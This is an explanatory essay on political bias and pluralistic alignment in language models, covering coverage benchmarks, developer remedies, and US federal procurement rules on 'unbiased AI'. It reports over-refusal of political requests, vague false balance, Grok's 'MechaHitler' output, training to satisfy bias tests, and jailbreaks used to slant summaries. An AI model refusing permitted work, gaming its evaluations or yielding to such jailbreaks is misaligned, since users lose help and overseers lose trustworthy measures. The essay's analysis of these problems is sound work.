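Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values, rather than fitting a model to an average of everyone's preferences. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that developers often present this averaging as democratic even though it erases legitimate differences.

The three goals that Sorensen and colleagues define correspond loosely to different standards of fairness:

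- A steerable model, which adopts a perspective on request, comes closest to equal quality. Somebody must decide which perspectives to allow, and a model told to write as a conservative may produce a stereotype.
- A distributional model follows public support, but across many replies instead of within one. It needs a target population, and a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious one.
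- An Overton-pluralistic model only has to include every reasonable view. This is weaker than equal space, because a reply with 190 words for the curfew and 10 against would qualify.

According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, alignment training already moves models from distributional pluralism toward Overton pluralism. Aligned models write longer replies that combine information a base model would spread over several replies.

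The Overton goal depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Either condition is enough, so if most of the city's residents believe that curfews reduce crime, that belief counts as reasonable despite the studies, unless a developer adds a rule to exclude it.

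#### How many views does a reply represent?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this goal into a test. They recruited 1,208 Americans and asked each of them three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented them. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A reply covers a view if the people who hold it give the reply an average of at least 4 out of 5. The score for a question is

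coverage = views covered ÷ all views found

On gun control, participants had six distinct views. A reply that covered only two of them, the call for stricter laws (held by 61% of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by its popularity and would give the same reply 0.66. Choosing between the versions means deciding whether to treat views equally or follow public support.

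The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score only to 0.69. The average reply may still have mentioned more than 39% of the views, because people may not feel represented by a brief or bland mention, and members of a large group may disagree about whether a reply speaks for them. On the weighted score, seven of the eight models did worse than an imaginary model that always satisfied only the largest group.

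A reply can also score well on coverage by padding, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in a reply that people hold or consider defensible. A reply that included all six views on gun control and six invented ones would have a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5.

More pluralistic models may also look less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the coverage of seven models with how slanted Americans found the same models in a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (the correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41). With only seven models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5, so the trade-off is possible but not established. It would make sense, though, because a vague reply can avoid offending either party without representing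 anyone's views.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) used a different test, based on claims from online discussions, and found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. The people most likely to benefit from other views may therefore hear fewer of them.

### Who decides that a question is contested?

Before applying any of these standards, somebody has to decide whether a question is contested and which positions count as sides. Public opinion is one possible guide. Stray and colleagues suggest a method that picks *k* positions to represent a population of *n* people, so that any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people gets a fair share of representation. In the curfew example, choosing two positions would guarantee representation only to groups that make up at least half the city, so the 30% who oppose the curfew could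 go unrepresented. Choosing four would lower the threshold to 25% and guarantee them representation.

This method includes any position that enough people hold, so a popular falsehood would qualify. Stray and colleagues reply that an idea with that many supporters is already part of public debate, and that a group shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. They make an exception for cases such as incitement to violence. Their reply is a good reason to discuss a popular false claim, but the model should still say it is false.

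Experts are a better guide to factual questions, but expertise can't establish how much freedom people should give up for safer streets. Widely accepted norms could settle some value questions, though people disagree about which norms are settled. Fisher and colleagues tested models on statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and expected plain answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. They regard this as excessive caution, and for a right such as freedom from slavery, they are surely correct. But the declaration also includes a right to medical care, and Stray and colleagues included among their divisive issues whether the federal government must make sure all Americans have health coverage.

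Developers currently make most of these decisions for their users. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) argues that the boundaries of acceptable disagreement need public procedures that respect rights and that people can challenge. Wikipedia's editors already argue in public over which views are too marginal to include. A chatbot has to answer new questions within seconds, so people could use such a procedure to set general rules and review examples, but not to settle each case.

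### When parties and countries differ

If developers define the two sides by party, a fair answer has to change whenever a party changes its position, as Republicans did on tariffs. Stray and colleagues avoid this by asking people where they stand on each issue, so a model judged this way can keep the same answer when a party changes its position. Their participants often combined liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual left-right divide.

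*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that any list of acceptable viewpoints is unstable because new views emerge and old ones fade. It proposes instead modelling the roles that shape people's views. For the curfew, these might include police officers, parents and teenagers. Roles probably change more slowly than party platforms, but someone would still have to choose which ones to include.

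Fair treatment is harder to define across countries, because one model serves people whose political centres are far apart. Suppose 70% of people support a policy in one country and 30% support it in another of the same size. Combining the two populations gives an even split that describes neither country. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the set of acceptable views vary between groups, and Fisher and colleagues want separate descriptions of a model's biases for different countries and languages.

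Adapting to each country has its own risks. Where a government punishes dissent, surveys may make a suppressed view look rare, and a model that relied on them would help keep it hidden. Adaptation also breaks uniform neutrality, since people in different countries would get different answers to the same question. A model could reduce both problems by giving the same account of the evidence everywhere and naming the country whose debate it describes.

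## What do developers and governments do about tilt, and does it work?

Developers mainly try to reduce tilt by instructing a model to be balanced or training it to be. Both approaches seem to help, but companies rarely publish comparisons showing how much each one helps. The US government has also set rules for the models it buys, but it isn't yet clear whether those rules have made any model fairer.

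### Neutral instructions

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt, since it needs no training. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested one in their study of 24 models. People found a model's answers less slanted when the researchers had told it to be neutral. Harrison reports that they also rated these answers as better and were more likely to trust them. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced perceived slant particularly among Republicans, who also said they were modestly more interested in using the models in future.

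The instruction seems to work by making models more ambivalent. Their answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides". On the death penalty, a Google model's neutral answer included strong arguments for both positions and a statement that the states remain divided.

This experiment measured only what readers perceived, and an answer can sound more careful without treating the two sides more equally. When Debevc and colleagues told a Gemma model to answer as a centrist, it chose milder options but mostly stayed on the same side, so a neutral instruction may soften a lean more than it removes it. The questions in the experiment were also about values, and Hall warns that neutrality is "not a panacea" where facts or firm principles should outweigh readers' impressions.

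Anthropic puts similar instructions in the system prompt of Claude.ai, its chatbot. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and should present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. It should also pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support. Anthropic reports that the system prompt can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof, and gives no scores for the same model with and without it. Newer Claude models score close to the maximum on paired prompts even without a system prompt, so that test can no longer show much benefit from adding one.

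### Character training at Anthropic

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for replies that better match a list of character traits written in the first person. The list has included political traits since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to discuss subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. According to Anthropic, a document called Claude's constitution states the principle of equal treatment, character training builds it into the model, and the system prompt repeats it in each conversation.

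Some of the traits conflict with even-handedness as Anthropic measures it. Under one, Claude should not produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". The paired prompts include requests for persuasive political essays, and a model that took this trait too literally would refuse them or write weak essays. This could affect both sides equally, but if the model treated one side's rhetoric as more alarming, the trait would cause the unequal treatment that the training is supposed to prevent.

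Claude's high scores are consistent with character training being effective, but they don't prove it. Anthropic's two posts on the method don't compare otherwise identical models with and without the traits, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude in the 2025 test. Outside scrutiny may help, and in April 2026 Anthropic was working with three organisations, including the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, to review how its models handle free expression and politics.

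### OpenAI's rules on objectivity

OpenAI's Model Spec has a principle called "Seeking the Truth Together", which OpenAI summarises as objectivity by default, with the user in control. The model should answer a neutral question with the range of legitimate views, but it can make one side's case if the user asks for it.

The GPT-5 models did better than their predecessors on the test that OpenAI based on these rules. But OpenAI doesn't say which changes produced the improvement, and GPT-5 differed from its predecessors in many ways besides its political training, so we can't tell whether writing the rules down caused it.

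### Rebalancing the training data

A developer could instead balance the examples a model learns from. Ceron and colleagues counted about 2,270 left-leaning and 360 right-leaning answers in every 100,000 of OLMo 3's example answers. To equalise them, a developer would have to delete about 1,910 left-leaning answers (84% of them) per 100,000, or add the same number of right-leaning ones.

Deleting that many could do harm, because some documents counted as left-leaning seem to teach the model to avoid stereotypes and be respectful. Adding documents avoids this, but somebody has to write or find them. Equal numbers also don't guarantee an even-handed model, since the examples on one side may be longer, better argued or more extreme.

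Small experiments suggest that training on balanced examples can reduce tilt. Balanced fine-tuning undid the partisan preference of Liu and colleagues' Llama model, though Graham and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a mixture of examples also depends on the model's starting point. These experiments used narrow datasets, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one on the full training data of a large chatbot.

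### Corrections while the model is running

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes remedies that a company can apply while a model is writing, to counter people who deliberately try to slant its summaries. When a prompt contained a single biased instruction, telling the model to reason step by step brought its summaries close to the neutral baseline. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules, the researchers had the model repeatedly remove biased parts from its summary. They also used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a model to resist this kind of manipulation.

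These methods protect a summary against a biased user more clearly than they correct a model's default lean. If a model's ordinary summaries already favour one side, returning to its ordinary behaviour leaves that tilt in place. A model that edits its own work may also miss a slant it doesn't recognise, and each extra round of editing takes more time and computing power.

*Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) changes a model's hidden states as it writes. The researchers start with pairs of contrasting statements from the Political Compass Test and use them to find a steering vector, a direction that separates the two political poles. In its simplest form, steering replaces each hidden state *h* with

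h′ = h + γv

where *v* is the steering vector and γ sets the strength of the correction. The method adjusts this strength as the model writes. To make one correction work across languages, the researchers first rotate the hidden states for each language to line up with those for English.

They measure success by how much closer to zero the bias score moves:

ΔBias = |bias before| − |bias after|

A model that goes from −3 to −1 improves by 2, but so does one that goes from −3 to +1, even though it has switched sides. A model that goes from −3 to 0 gets the best possible result, even if its answers have become random, like those of the smallest Gemma model, rather than balanced. A good test of steering would therefore also check whether the model still writes accurate, useful answers for both sides.

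### What neutrality can cost

A developer can reduce visible tilt by making a model refuse political requests, but users then lose help they wanted, even if the refusals fall equally on both sides. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of political requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%.

A developer who fears accusations of bias has an incentive to make a chatbot vague. American broadcasters had a similar incentive under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required licensed stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall notes that, according to critics, the rule led many broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects altogether.

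Another risk is false balance. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini said individuals should decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed that answer. Teaching a model to recognize when a question has a clear answer is harder, because a model instructed to present both sides can do so even when a question doesn't have two reasonable sides.

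Attempts to correct one bias can also create another. Hall describes hasty changes to Grok, which Musk had promised to make politically neutral. After the changes, the model called itself "MechaHitler" and expressed extreme views. Earlier, an image generator trained to show diversity had overcorrected in the other direction, producing historically false pictures of popes and Vikings.

Developers may also train a model to satisfy the test rather than its users, and Hall argues that companies shouldn't grade themselves. Large surveys like Hall's cost too much to run for every new model, so Hall suggests that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train an automated judge on their answers. The ratings would then depend less on the company's own views, though a developer could still train a model to score well with that judge.

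### Which remedies reach other companies' products?

Many people use a language model inside another company's product, such as a customer service chatbot or a news app. The company accesses the model through a developer interface (API) and usually writes its own system prompt. Anthropic's standards for political answers on its own platforms don't bind these companies, which can configure Claude to reflect their own values as long as they follow Anthropic's usage policy.

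| Remedy | Does it reach users of another company's product? |
|---|---|
| System prompt of the developer's own chatbot | No, unless the other company copies it |
| Character training or training on a written rulebook | Yes, but the company's instructions or fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Rebalanced training data | Yes, with the same limitation |
| Step-by-step reasoning or self-correction prompts | Only if the company adds them |
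| Steering of hidden states | Only if whoever runs the model applies it |

A developer that relies on its system prompt can therefore offer an even-handed chatbot while supplying a tilted model to everyone else. Tests through an API, such as Zuñiga's and Poole-Dayan's, are better evidence of what other companies receive, although each company's instructions can change the result again.

### The US executive order

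President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- Truth-seeking. A model must answer requests for facts or analysis truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
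- Ideological neutrality. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The order defines DEI broadly, to include the distortion of facts about race or sex, discrimination on either basis, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. As examples of the problem, the order describes the image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people, and a model's answer that a user shouldn't misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

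The rule on built-in judgments uses the word "intentionally", so an unintended tilt wouldn't clearly break it, even if the tilt were large. Much of the tilt that researchers have measured may be unintended, coming from web text, raters' preferences or side effects of harmlessness training. A deliberate slant could be acceptable under the rule if the developer disclosed it, although the same principle also requires the model to be neutral and nonpartisan.

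Contracts under the order must require compliance. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

### What vendors must disclose

On 11 December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explaining how agencies should apply the order. The memo relies on documents from vendors and sets two levels of disclosure.

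| Level | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase | An acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, system or data; guides for users; a way for users to report outputs that break the principles |
| Enhanced, if the agency wants more | System prompts; content filters; training steps that affect accuracy; results and methods of bias tests; training done abroad; changes made to comply with foreign rules; changes added by a reseller |

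OMB gives paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic uses, as one example of a bias test. But this example falls under the enhanced level, so a vendor could meet the minimum without testing for political bias. The section on resellers is useful because a company that sells another developer's model to an agency can change the model's political tilt with a system prompt or further training.

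Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must put the requirements into new contracts. They should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending those contracts. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The rules in late 2026

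The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the federal government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI. The wording on ideology became stricter and then much weaker. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* compares the first two drafts, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version.

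| Version | Contractor's duty | Wording on ideology |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make commercial efforts to ensure that the model follows the principles | Bans manipulation in favour of ideological dogma, with DEI as an example |
| June draft | Ensure that the model follows them | Keeps the ban but doesn't mention DEI |
| Final clause | Use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective | Drops the ban on building in partisan judgments, but lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

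The final clause took effect on 19 October. The government can suspend a model at any time, and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs can't exceed 25% of the affected order.

That cap could make the penalty trivial for some models. In September 2025 xAI agreed to provide Grok for 42 cents per agency. If GSA signed a similar deal under the new clause and based the cap on the price, xAI would owe at most about ten cents per agency for the model's removal. Losing future government business would be a far stronger deterrent.

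The Pentagon has kept closer to the order's wording. In a memo of 20 October, it gave its buyers templates for applying the Unbiased AI Principles and reminded them that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department can adapt the language to its own purchases. A vendor could therefore have to meet the full principles when selling a model to the military, but only make a reasonable effort when selling the same model to a civilian agency.

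### Are the rules too vague?

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles and called the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, also quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports tests for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry worries that officials could use the phrase to reject any content they dislike.

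The word "unsolicited" narrows the phrase by excluding partisan speeches that users request, but it doesn't define what counts as ideological in an answer to a neutral question. An official might object to a paragraph on systemic racism in a history of American housing, and the contractor would have no definition to cite in defending it.

The order's defenders can argue that some flexibility is deliberate, since the order directed OMB to account for technical limits, avoid excessive detail and let vendors comply in different ways. A precise rule, such as a minimum score on one test, would be easier to enforce but easier to game. But flexibility helps officials as well as vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an administration could still use the final clause to pressure companies, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

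### Is the order itself partisan?

The order names only DEI as an example of an ideological dogma, and all its examples of biased models involve ideas associated with the left. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a briefing on the order, calls the implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

The two principles can also conflict. Suppose an official asks a model for the evidence on unconscious bias in hiring. Truth-seeking requires the model to describe the research accurately, including its weaknesses. But the order lists incorporating the concept of unconscious bias as a form of DEI, so a vendor might make the model avoid the subject to protect its contract.

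In the order's defence, its ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides, and OMB removed the reference to DEI when it restated the principles. Democrats in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also perceived a left lean, so the concern isn't only a Republican one. This evidence justifies attention to tilt, but not a definition that treats one side's concepts as the main example.

A neutral rule can also become partisan through unequal enforcement. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) reports that civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told OMB that Grok violated the order, citing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the penalties for selling an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok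 writes that, as of March 2026, the administration had imposed no such penalty and was expanding its use of Grok.

Hickok's other main criticism is that the government relies on vendors to evaluate themselves. OMB requires no independent tests of political bias, and complaints about bad outputs usually go to the vendor. OMB does tell agencies to create their own reporting process, which partly answers the criticism about complaints. But the public can't see the complaints or the test results, and often can't tell which version of a model an agency uses.

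### Free speech

Hall warns that a demand for AI free from ideological bias could become government censorship if nobody defines bias. Developers usually want to sell one model to everybody, so if a developer changes its model to win federal contracts, the government's preferences also shape the answers that private users receive.

The order's justification is that the government is acting as a buyer. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company can still sell any model it likes to the public. It could also make a separate version for the government, which would protect private users from the order's effect but make the government's version harder for outsiders to check.

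The order's influence on developers is difficult to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of it. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, describes the pressure on Anthropic at the time, including accusations of liberal bias from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. But Anthropic had begun its political character training more than a year before the order, so the timing alone doesn't show that the order caused the work.

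### A choice among slanted models

Some people would prefer a market in which developers openly offer models with different viewpoints. Hall thinks users would feel less coerced in such a market because no company would be dictating its values to everyone. Conservatives and socialists, for example, could each choose a model that shares their views. Competition would also avoid reliance on a single neutral standard, which can favour the status quo and leave little room for new ideas.

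Newspapers once worked this way. Hall cites research by Matthew Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, who found that almost 90% of American urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a link to a party. As printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, newspapers also began to compete on neutral facts. This history suggests that a free market doesn't have to stay partisan, and that some neutral products can succeed without a law requiring them.

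The market for chatbots may not offer much choice yet. Most major models lean in the same direction, and a chatbot's political label doesn't guarantee that its answers will match. Gab's Arya, for example, gave mostly left-leaning answers. Users also can't easily tell what a chatbot's private answer left out, whereas newspaper readers can compare a front page with a rival's.

Hall mainly worries that people who choose a model for its values may hear only what they already believe. It is unclear how many people want such a model, because Hall's data and those of Stray and colleagues suggest different answers. The city-budget experiment suggests that being open about a model's slant may not protect the people who choose it.

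Choice also doesn't help people who are subject to a model somebody else selected, such as those whose posts a platform removes or whose job applications an employer screens with AI. A market of slanted chatbots could work for personal advice, but moderation, hiring and public services would still need even-handed models.

A compromise is to keep the default neutral and let users ask for a viewpoint, as OpenAI's rules allow. Users get some of the choice that a separate model for each camp would offer, and the developer avoids fine-tuning on partisan examples, which can spread a slant to unrelated subjects. The developer would still decide which viewpoints to allow and how faithfully the model represents them.
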